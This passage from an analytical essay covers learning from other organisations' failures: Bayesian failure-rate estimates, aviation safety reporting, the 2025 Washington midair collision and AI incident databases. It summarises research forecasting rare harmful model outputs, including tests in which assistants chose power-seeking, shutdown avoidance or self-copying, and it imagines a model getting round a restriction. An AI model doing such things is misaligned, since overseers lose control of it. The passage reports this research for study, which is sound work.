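Pooling reports also loses detail. Tamuz compared ASRS with a programme at American Airlines, in which the airline, its pilots' union and the FAA reviewed reports together. The airline's analysts could investigate their own procedures and change the confusing ones. ASRS analysts see events from many airlines, but they remove the airlines' names, so nobody can use their data to find a fault specific to one airline.

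### What a reader can take from a published record

An operator outside the pool can use the pool's results if someone publishes them. For example, a public record might show six failures in 300 operator-years, while a secret operator of a similar system has had three years without a failure.

Statisticians often combine the two with the gamma-Poisson rule. They describe what they know about the rate with a gamma distribution, whose two parameters act like a number of events *a* and a number of years *b*, and whose average is *a*/*b*. After an operator sees *k* events in *T* years, the new average is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *T*). Here that is (6 + 0)/(300 + 3), or about 0.02 events a year.

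Without the published record, the operator needs another starting assumption. A common choice for someone who knows almost nothing is half an event in zero years. After three years without an event, the estimated average rate is 0.5/3, or about 0.17 events a year, more than eight times the estimate made with the published record.

The operator's system may differ from the ones in the record. An analyst can allow for this by counting the record at a tenth of its size, as 0.6 failures in 30 years. The tenth is a judgement, and another analyst might choose a half or a hundredth. The average barely changes, to 0.6/33, or 0.018, but the standard deviation, a measure of the uncertainty, rises from 0.008 to 0.023.

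| What the operator starts from | Average rate after three clean years | 95% upper limit | Average rate if the three years included one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published record | 0.17 a year | 0.64 a year | 0.50 a year |
| The record at full weight | 0.020 a year | 0.035 a year | 0.023 a year |
| The record at a tenth of its weight | 0.018 a year | 0.065 a year | 0.048 a year |

Even the discounted record lowers the upper limit to about a tenth of what the operator could reach alone. (The limit without a record is 0.64 and not 1 because the vague starting assumption leans towards low rates.)

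Discounting does not correct a record that is wrong for the operator's system. If the operator's equipment fails ten times as often as everyone else's, the average after three years without a failure is still 0.018. Discounting only makes the estimate move faster once the operator has a failure of its own, as the last column shows.

The secret operator can do this calculation by reading the pooled record, without joining. The pool loses little by its absence, because its three clean years would add only 1% to the record. The loss would be greater if the operator had a kind of failure that nobody else had seen.

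The published record has to include the 300 operator-years as well as the six failures. ASRS reports do not include a figure for total operating time, so a reader cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

### Rare behaviour in AI models

Operators of AI models usually measure exposure by the number of uses, and a popular model can be used billions of times. Suppose a model does something harmful once in ten million uses. An organisation that uses it a million times has about a 10% chance of seeing this. A developer whose customers use it a billion times should expect about 100 cases.

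If the smaller organisation sees no cases, the 3/*T* rule gives it an upper bound of three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate, so it would have to allow for as many as 3,000 cases in a billion uses. Its record also becomes less useful when it moves to a new version of the model, because it then has to discount its own past data much as it would discount another organisation's.

The formula treats all uses as alike, but some requests are much more likely than others to bring out a harmful answer, and once somebody finds such a request, failures can come in clusters. An organisation is then less likely to see any failure at all than the formula suggests for the same average rate.

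In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences between requests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they tested. A model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a refusal thousands of times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour the elicitation probability. An ordinary test records whether one answer was harmful, but the elicitation probability also shows how likely a harmful answer was when the model gave a harmless one.

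Their method extrapolates from a small test to a much larger number of requests:

1. Find the elicitation probability *p* of each test request. The tester can sample many answers, or calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
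4. Extend the line to requests too rare to appear in the test, such as the worst one in 100,000.

In practice, if the worst request in a sample produces the harmful answer once in 10^k tries, k shrinks by a constant factor each time the sample grows tenfold. Suppose k is 6 for the worst of 100 requests and 5 for the worst of 1,000. Each tenfold increase then multiplies k by 5/6. Two more bring it to about 3.5, so the worst of 100,000 requests should produce the answer about once in 3,000 tries. This extrapolation assumes that the tail of the distribution has the Gumbel shape, one of three general shapes allowed by extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums.

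Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. The average miss was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, missed by 2.4 powers of ten on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they lead a developer to think its model is safer than it is.

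Small probabilities can add up to a large risk. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data, and their forecasts of this combined risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

They also tested the method on ordinary use. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an AI assistant for a job such as sales or medicine, and then gave the assistant multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would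 most want a forecast.

The longest forecasts were for 1,000 times as many requests as had been tested. An organisation that tested 1,000 requests and wanted to know about a billion would have to forecast for a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it would have been too expensive. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt.

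An operator can also search for the behaviour directly, by refining prompts or retraining the model until it appears. This resembles imagining events that did not happen, and it has a similar weakness. Jones and colleagues note that an operator can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and miss others by searching in the wrong place.

Researchers have tried to make rare behaviour easier to study. One approach is to make the behaviour more likely, for instance with a prompt or by altering the model's internal activations, and then correct the estimated probability for that increase. The correction becomes unreliable if the model misbehaves in different ways under these changes than it would without them.

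To measure how serious this problem is, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts for *PosteriorBench*, using a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They searched the answers for simple unwanted features, such as swearing or a switch into Chinese, which gave them real examples of behaviour with probabilities from one in ten to one in 100,000. They then tested whether methods that need less computation could produce similar examples.

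None of the methods was accurate and also used little compute. Prompting and altering activations stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, when their results were still far from the genuine examples. Training the model on genuine examples did better after about a million runs, but finding those examples by ordinary sampling takes about 100,000 runs for each example of the rarest behaviours tested. A behaviour that appears once in ten million uses would take about ten million runs per example.

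An organisation that holds a model's weights can do all this work in secret, whereas the operator of a secret reactor cannot study meltdowns this way. But Jones and colleagues chose their substances in advance, and Xun and colleagues wrote a text pattern for each behaviour before searching. An organisation is unlikely to test for a failure it has never heard of. If it reads a report of one, it can run the same request many times on its own copy of the model and estimate how often it fails. This is practical for a single answer, but an agent's failure several hours into a task would take far more time and computing to reproduce.

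## Studies of learning from other organisations' failures

Reading about another company's failure gives an operator something to check, but does not necessarily make the operator safer. Management researchers have tried to measure whether companies do become safer this way. They usually choose an industry whose accidents are public, follow each company for many years, and test whether its accident rate falls as its own failures and those of other companies accumulate.

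Some, but not all, organisations clearly did better as others gained experience or had accidents. Airlines improved after one another's accidents but learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. Every organisation in these studies was publicly known, so it is hard to say how much they learned by reading and how much from regulators, suppliers and each other.

### Which airlines learned from the others

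In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Two coders read the NTSB's account of each one and sorted its causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds. Haunschild and Sullivan then estimated how each airline's rate of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures depended on its failures in the previous three years, allowing for its size, age and profits.

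The study mainly examined whether varied failures teach more than similar ones. It measured variety with the index −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Airlines with more varied failures later had fewer accidents and incidents. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.07. But airlines with more varied failures also tended to have had more of them (the correlation was 0.82), so the effect of variety is difficult to separate from the effect of number.

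An airline executive told researchers how studying different accidents together can help. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing, and the ice caused an accident. Within a year, mechanics forgot to refit covers on an aircraft's engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline studied them together and realised that the pilots and mechanics had both been hurrying to get flights out on time. Staff who knew about only one accident could not have seen this, which is a problem for any organisation that keeps its teams from knowing about each other's work.

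Haunschild and Sullivan measured the rest of the industry's experience by the total miles all airlines had flown. Across the whole sample, that mileage had no clear effect on accidents and incidents. When they split the airlines by fleet, those with several types of aircraft had fewer accidents and incidents as the industry's mileage grew, while those with one type or only a few did not. Further tests suggested that only the large major carriers benefited. Ingram and Baum had similarly reported in 1997 that generalist companies gained more from their industry's experience than specialists did.

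The size of the airline effect is hard to believe. For airlines with mixed fleets, the estimate is about two fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures each time the industry's accumulated mileage doubled. It doubled about four times during the study, which implies a fall of about eight, but these airlines averaged only 2.82. Mileage also rose every year alongside better technology and changing rules, and Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that their measure includes these too.

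The airlines with uniform fleets are the more useful comparison for a secret operator. They could read the same NTSB reports and ASRS bulletins as the large carriers, and they had more to gain because their accident and incident rate was much higher, at 7.42. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that large carriers get better information about the industry, have departments to analyse it and face more pressure from the FAA. If they are right, publishing a lesson isn't enough unless someone at the receiving organisation has the job of reading it. A secret operator could give someone that job, but no regulator would press it to act.

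Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied airline accidents and near misses from 1990 to 2007. They used fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for event counts that compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines do not distort the result. Airlines' safety improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. It did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning.

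Studies of how organisations learn from their own failures have to account for luck. An airline that has an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year even if it changes nothing. Luck is less of a problem in studies of learning from others, because one airline's crash does not mean that another has just had a bad year. But the FAA may respond to the crash with a new rule for all airlines, and an airline that merely obeys the rule will look as if it has learned from the crash.

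### Railroads, banks and rockets

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, the rate it would regard as satisfactory. Railroads near that level learned mostly from their own experience, while those far from it benefited less from their own experience and more from that of other railroads. Baum and Dahlin interpret this as managers refining what they already do when performance is about as expected, and searching more widely when it is not.

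Researchers usually assume that organisations set their aspirations partly by their own past performance and partly by that of similar organisations. A secret operator can compare itself with others only if those others publish their failure rates. Otherwise it may think its own record is normal and see no reason to learn from others.

Some of the railroads' improvement may have had other causes. Congress removed much of the economic regulation of railroads in 1980, early in the period, and many of the companies later merged. A merger also lets a company learn from another railroad's experience without relying on published reports.

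In a chapter on the same industry, Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours*, list four ways in which an organisation can learn from accidents:

1. It analyses its own.
2. It copies what others did after theirs.
3. It adopts recommendations that an outside agency made after investigating a particular accident.
4. Regulators study accidents across the industry and change the rules.

A secret operator can do the first in private. It can also use agencies' published findings, although no inspector will check whether it followed the recommendations. Copying other operators is harder, because they may announce that they have fixed a fault without saying how.

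Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied the survival of American commercial banks. They found that failures and near-failures in a bank's own local market did more to help it survive than those elsewhere, whether the troubled institution was a bank or a thrift (a savings institution that mainly made home loans). An earlier conference paper of theirs covered the industry's failures from 1984 to 1998, when many banks and thrifts went under.

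The local advantage has at least two possible explanations. Nearby banks lend to similar customers and depend on the same economy, so their mistakes are more relevant. Bankers in the same town also know one another and hire each other's staff, so they hear details that are never published. A distant bank could choose to study cases that resemble its own, but it would still miss those details. Survival is also an imperfect sign of learning, since a bank may last longer only because a local competitor has closed.

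Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn*, found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that the size of a failure and the organisation's previous experience affected how much it learned. This comparison is less direct evidence on whether lessons pass between organisations. Outsiders can often see that a launch has failed, but they may need the launcher's own data to know why.

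### Reading compared with being known

The organisations in each industry could learn through some channels that were open to anyone and others that required them to be known:

| Industry | Open to any reader | Available only to a known organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines, studied by Haunschild and Sullivan and Madsen and colleagues | NTSB reports, FAA rules, the ASRS database | FAA inspections, notices from aircraft makers to their customers |
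| Railroads, studied by Dahlin and Baum | Accident investigations, federal rules | Safety inspections, contact through shared track and freight cars |
| Banks, studied by Kim and Miner | News of closures, published accounts | Visits from examiners, local contacts |
| Launch organisations, studied by Madsen and Desai | News of failed launches, published inquiries | Shared contractors, private briefings |

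The main results do not distinguish between learning from public reports and learning through inspectors and suppliers. A secret operator could learn nearly as much as a known one if most of the learning came from public reports, but if most of it came through inspectors and suppliers, the studies would overstate what reading alone can achieve. The best-supported finding about learning between airlines is somewhat encouraging for operators that cannot join a sharing scheme, because it concerns accidents, which the NTSB investigates and reports on publicly.

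Organisations in close contact can also fail to learn from each other. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. These were the only two airlines flying Concorde regularly, so each had a strong reason to learn from the other. The changes might not have prevented the crash.

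A secret operator also differs from the companies in the samples in how often it fails. Haunschild and Sullivan had to leave out about a third of their airline-years because the airline had had no accidents or incidents in the previous three years, so they could not measure how varied its failures were. They corrected their estimates for this, but the main results still come from airlines with recent failures. An operator with one system and no recent failures is more like the cases they left out.

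### Near misses that look like successes

On a flight of the space shuttle Atlantis, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster rocket. The mission went well, and NASA did little to follow up on the damage. In January 2003, insulation broke off during Columbia's launch, and the resulting damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators recommended 29 changes. Desai compared the two cases in the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) and attributed the different responses to NASA having treated the Atlantis flight as a success.

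*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments in which participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and significantly differently from the one who failed. Some participants were students, but others were NASA employees or contractors, so experience of risky projects evidently did not prevent people from judging a near miss like a success.

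In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave people data on how often something failed and asked them to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often, because the risk felt lower to them.

An operator can reasonably lower its estimate of a risk after a lucky escape. Suppose it thinks a shortcut leads to disaster either one time in two or one time in ten, and considers both rates equally likely. Its estimate of the risk is 30%. After one escape, the lower rate becomes more likely and the estimate falls to about 24%. But an operator that already knows from a long record that the risk is 30% should not change its estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily believing the probability had fallen.

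How people interpret a near miss affects what they learn from it. In a summary on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site about disaster risk, the researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, which people take as evidence that they are safe, from "vulnerable" ones, which people take as evidence that they are in danger. If trees happen to shield a house from a mudslide, the owner can conclude either that the house is well placed or that it was nearly destroyed. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines how near misses can make people more or less willing to take risks.

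These experiments mostly used imaginary situations, and people may be more careful when their own lives or jobs are at stake. But the airline data support the same conclusion, since airlines improved only after near misses that looked dangerous. Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world, so other industries probably overlook even more of them.

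A secret operator may find it harder to correct a comforting interpretation of a near miss. Suppose its AI model gets round a restriction and an engineer stops it in time. The team could conclude that human supervision works, or that the restriction failed and an engineer happened to be watching. Everyone who knows works for the same organisation and may prefer the first. In 1974, United's staff checked the Dulles chart with their own pilots, but a TWA or Air Force pilot might have told them that other crews had misunderstood the same kind of clearance.

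Outsiders can also fail to act on a danger, as they did after Davis-Besse, and their scrutiny can make people defensive. Haunschild and Sullivan cite a study by Morris and Moore, who found that private pilots tended to learn more from their accident experience than airline pilots did, and attributed this to airline pilots having to answer to supervisors. Staff at a secret operator also answer to supervisors, though having no regulator to fear might make them more honest with each other.

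The operator could also try to correct the problem internally. According to the engineering magazine Design World, Madsen and others studied NASA's records of in-flight anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised the importance of a project and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. An operator could do this without outside help if its leaders want to hear about near misses.

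Published accounts of other organisations' disasters could help too, because they show how a harmless-looking event can end. A failure rate alone may not be enough. Dillon-Merrill (2020), the same Robin Dillon who ran the experiments, argues that people with different experiences of near misses judge the same facts about a hazard differently, and that the story told alongside the facts can change how they react. For this purpose, a detailed account of one accident may be more useful to a secret operator than a table of incidents.

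### How long the lessons last

Haunschild and Sullivan tried several ways of counting an airline's past failures, including using its whole record since 1983. The best fit came from counting only the previous three years, with full weight for failures one year earlier, two-thirds for those two years earlier, and one-third for those three years earlier. This suggests that the benefit of a failure fades within about three years, but it is weak evidence of the exact speed because their main results changed little with other weights.

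An airline may also stop benefiting from an old failure for reasons other than forgetting. It may have replaced the aircraft involved, or new procedures may have made the lesson irrelevant. Researchers studying accident rates cannot easily distinguish these causes from forgetting.

Madsen and Desai found that launch organisations lost knowledge gained from failures more slowly than knowledge gained from successes. Desai said the lessons of failure lasted for years, while those of success were often fleeting. If the same holds elsewhere, an operator with a long run of successes may be losing what it learned from them while growing more confident.

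Organisations in a sharing network can still forget lessons. Lochbaum complained that nuclear plants struggled to make fixes last, even though both the NRC and INPO were checking on them. But a network can at least repeat a lesson, as INPO did with its reminders about common faults, and its visitors can notice when a plant has dropped a precaution.

Known organisations also have a record of their failures that doesn't depend on their own staff. Someone who joins an airline today can read the NTSB's report on an accident the airline had decades ago, even if everyone involved has left. A secret operator's new staff can read about other organisations' failures in the same way, but only the operator has a record of its own failures. If it did not write down why it adopted a precaution, a new engineer might see no purpose in the precaution and remove it.

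## Pooled airline data and the 2025 collision over Washington

U.S. airlines pool reports from their staff and recordings from ordinary flights, and a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) searches the combined data for hazards. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Data from before the collision showed thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners there. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and the FAA, which did, had not acted on the danger.

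### From reports to flight recordings

An airline pilot who has a near miss with a helicopter can report it both to ASRS and to her own airline, through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee from the airline's management, the union and the FAA reviews the report. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists conditions for accepting it that resemble those for the ASRS waiver of penalties, such as prompt reporting and an inadvertent violation. Nobody can use an accepted report to discipline her, and federal rules protect it from public disclosure. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, and the FAA can match a controller's report with a pilot's account of the same event.

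Airlines also analyse recorder data from routine flights, a practice called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). The data can show, for example, that an airliner's collision-avoidance system sounded an alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew that another aircraft is near, while a resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend. Recorders capture nearly every resolution advisory, but only about 42% of flights record traffic advisories.

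Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s, after a series of crashes, to study accident data together and choose safety measures based on it. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, recalled in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that accidents had almost become normal by then. He said the effort depended on protecting information so that organisations could share it without fear of enforcement action.

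ASIAS followed in 2007. The FAA oversees it. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, removes identifying details from the data, combines them and sends the results to participants. The system had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. It can draw on hundreds of thousands of reports, radar data from more than 120 million flights and aircraft data from more than 32 million.

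| Data | Who can use them | Protection for those who supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Airline staff reports (ASAP) | The airline and ASIAS; other participants can ask for combined figures | No discipline for accepted reports, no public disclosure |
| Controllers' reports | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS | No discipline for accepted reports |
| Flight recordings (FOQA) | The airline and ASIAS; other participants can ask for combined figures | MITRE removes identifying details |
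| ASRS reports | Anyone can search the public database | NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use reports for enforcement |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | Senders can stay anonymous, but have no promise of immunity |

Even the NTSB has limited access to ASIAS. Under a 2012 agreement it can request only information related to specific US airline accidents, and the system's executive board must approve each request. The NTSB also needs the board's approval before it publishes anything it receives.

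### Sixteen years without a major crash

After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without another major crash. Sharing data probably helped, but over the same decades airliners gained better warning systems, and the FAA tightened its rules on pilots' rest and training. As with INPO, there is no similar group outside the network to compare its members with. Randolph also credits information sharing with some of the fall in fatal accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, but he says the improvement is levelling off.

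A long run without crashes also revealed little about a hazard at one airport.

### The collision

Helicopters crossing Washington often followed a charted path called Route 4 along the east bank of the Potomac, where they had to stay at or below 200 feet. Airliners landing on runway 33 crossed the same stretch of river. A helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and closer if it flew farther out over the water. The chart did not specify how far from the bank helicopters should fly.

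On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work. He asked the airliner, operated by PSA Airlines, to switch to runway 33. The helicopter crew said twice that they had it in sight, and he approved their requests to keep clear of it by eye. He also told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button at that moment, so the crew did not hear him. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony by NTSB chair Homendy (2026), puts the impact at about 278 feet. A faulty instrument probably made the helicopter pilots think they were 100 feet lower than they were, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

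The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. Their system did not issue an instruction to climb, because its designers had switched off resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent to avoid nuisance alarms. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reported that the NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach.

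### Close encounters in the existing data

Within weeks, ASIAS gave the NTSB counts of earlier encounters between commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Investigators then collected figures from other systems, several of which overlap:

| Source | Period | Events near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data analysed by ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically |
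| Airline flight recordings | 2021 to 2024 | 78 resolution advisories caused by helicopters |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls with helicopters |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls with helicopters |
| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls with helicopters |

The 15,214 encounters, about 13 a day, include some in which the pilots could see each other and were keeping apart as the rules allowed, so not all were near misses. The 85 closest encounters, all involving airplanes on arrival, are stronger evidence of danger.

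The airport did not stand out on the usual indicators. It had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights from February 2020 to February 2025, compared with a national average of 21.7. But aircraft did not issue these advisories at the low heights where the danger was greatest, and about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record traffic advisories. The FAA also monitored all traffic at each airport together, without analyzing helicopters separately. ASIAS had identified some risk near bridges farther along the river, where airliners were still high enough to receive the advisories.

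PSA participated and checked its ASIAS data every month, although the data arrived three to six months late. It did not have access to the radar data on how close aircraft came to each other, and did not identify a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The pilots' and controllers' unions, which helped review voluntary reports, had not identified it either.

### Why the FAA did not act

Some controllers in the airport's tower had recognised the danger years earlier. A 2013 near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area prompted the tower to form a working group, which proposed moving or removing the nearby section of Route 4. Members recalled that senior FAA managers gave little explanation for not adopting the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used the term for hazards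 on the ground.

The FAA also had an automated system for finding risky encounters. It flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of them as near midair collisions. Investigators found no evidence that the FAA had carried out its required annual reviews of the helicopter routes. A former safety specialist at the tower told them that managers often discouraged staff from reporting because it made the tower "look bad".

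The FAA accepts that it had enough information. Its administrator, Bedford, testified in *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident* that the problem was a failure to turn data into action. The failure after Davis-Besse was similar, in that the NRC had analysed the warning but did not send it to the plants. In Washington, though, the information was spread across several databases, and someone had to count the helicopter encounters separately to see how common they were.

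### What the Army could see

Military flights, including the Army's, made up 10,990 of the 13,866 helicopter flights on the Washington routes within five nautical miles of the airport between January 2024 and the end of January 2025. Yet the Army did not join ASIAS, ask the FAA for data or routinely use the information that the FAA published. Neither the Army nor the area's civilian helicopter operators took part in the programme that matched pilots' reports with controllers' reports.

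The Army learned very little from its own reporting systems. Pilots could file hazard reports with a safety officer, but the Army did not collect these centrally, and the brigade that flew the helicopter had received none from its pilots in the previous year. Pilots could also enter near misses in a computer system. When the Army searched that system for October 2019 to February 2025, it found 24 events, none of them near the airport. The battalion's five near-miss reports in the year before the collision included three collisions with wildlife and an off-duty event.

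Pilots told investigators that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, usually by talking to an officer after landing, so fear does not seem to explain the lack of reports. But these conversations left no record that others could count, and safety officers had little time to look for patterns. The battalion's safety officer spent about three-quarters of his working time on ground safety and occupational health. A survey in November 2024 had nevertheless rated the battalion's safety management 94% compliant.

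The Defense Department required a military version of FOQA unless an analysis showed it would not be cost-effective. The Army said it had asked for money to run such a program but had received none, so it analysed recordings from its Black Hawks only for maintenance. Later analysis of radar data found that 260 of 523 flights on the section of Route 4 where the collision happened had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The NTSB thought that if the Army had been analysing its own flights, it would probably have discovered this and asked why.

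Joining ASIAS would probably not have been enough, since PSA belonged and missed the danger. A direct warning might have done more. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning during the investigation that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' resolution advisories. An Army representative testified that such information would also have been valuable to the Army. The FAA had no established process for sending it.

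Such a process also has to identify the other aircraft. Investigators studied 366 resolution advisories near the airport and could confidently identify the intruder in only 123. Identification is particularly hard months later if the aircraft was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B, which lets controllers and suitably equipped aircraft track it. Army procedures prevented crews from turning on these broadcasts in flight, even when their mission was not sensitive. The NTSB found that this did not contribute to the collision, because controllers still had the helicopter on radar. But the same practice would make it harder to warn an operator that must hide its flights about a near miss it had caused without noticing.

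### Changes since the collision

The NTSB made 50 recommendations. It asked the Army to start monitoring flight data from its helicopters and to find out why pilots did not use its reporting systems. It asked the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft had been involved in a near miss, and to publish a database of close encounters based on an objective definition. An operator could use such a database to find dangerous places without joining ASIAS. In February 2026 Homendy complained in FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* that the FAA had begun analysing its data but still had not adopted a simple definition of a close call.

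The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 in March 2025, and a year later it told controllers to stop relying on pilots' eyesight to separate helicopters from airplanes around busy airports. Congress was slower. According to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026), the Senate passed a bill in December 2025 that failed in the House, and the House passed another in April 2026. Lawmakers were still negotiating that November.

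On 18 November 2026, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review commissioned by Congress. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reported that some of the weaknesses persisted and that the review made 25 recommendations, including standard training for military crews flying in the area. AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* reported the committee's finding that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes worked. The Army's risk assessment before the flight had not explicitly listed a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. According to the NTSB, the Army's final rating for the flight was "low" risk in every category. A second National Academies report will examine earlier close calls involving military aircraft.

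### Accident reports that nobody publishes

The NTSB's detailed account of the Washington collision is public, but many other accidents have no such public account. In November 2026 Mark Searle, safety director of the airlines' trade association IATA, said in The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* that only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules led to a published final report. These reports are generally due within a year, but China had still not published one on a 2022 China Eastern crash.

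Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, said investigating agencies usually blame a shortage of expert staff. Some cases are also sensitive because investigators suspect that someone brought the aircraft down deliberately. The missing half of the reports is therefore unlikely to be a random sample. A reader who finds no published case of a particular failure cannot assume it has never happened, but an airline can at least ask the manufacturer whether another customer has had the same problem.

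## Public AI incident databases and readers who cannot report back

Journalists write most of the public record of AI incidents, unlike the record of air crashes, which comes mostly from official investigators. Several public databases collect the journalists' stories. A secret operator can use these databases as freely as anyone else but cannot safely add its own failures.

### Who collects AI incidents

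The machine learning researcher Sean McGregor launched the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2020, in the hope that engineers who can look up past failures will avoid repeating them. He described it in a paper the following year. Its website names the FAA and FARS (the US government's record of fatal road crashes) as models. Unlike an ASRS report, which comes from someone involved, an AIID report is normally an already published article or study.

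*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the databases' definitions of an incident. The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so near misses qualify. In one case from February 2026, an alert that reportedly came from an AI system nearly led to a dialysis patient receiving unsuitable fluids, but a clinician stepped in.

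Anyone can submit a report to AIID, and the site encourages people to do so when in doubt, but a few people do most of the work. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, has contributed 902 incidents, anonymous contributors 156 and the next named person 93. The site lists only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor.

Editors approve each report and decide by hand whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. Two of those reports covered a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. The incident's summary lists 24 workers in hospital, while both articles also mention 54 who needed treatment. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

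The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger and relies on software instead of submissions. The software scans the world's news every day, groups articles about the same event, and writes a summary and a reason for its label. The monitor lists both incidents, which by the OECD's definition require actual harm, and "hazards" that could plausibly lead to harm. In mid-September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards combined. Some entries are not events in the ordinary sense. In December 2026, for example, it included interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could cause human extinction.

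The third database is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), which takes submissions from the public and has people curate its entries. Its definition includes events that could have caused harm, but only if they become public. A secret operator's incident therefore cannot qualify until somebody exposes it.

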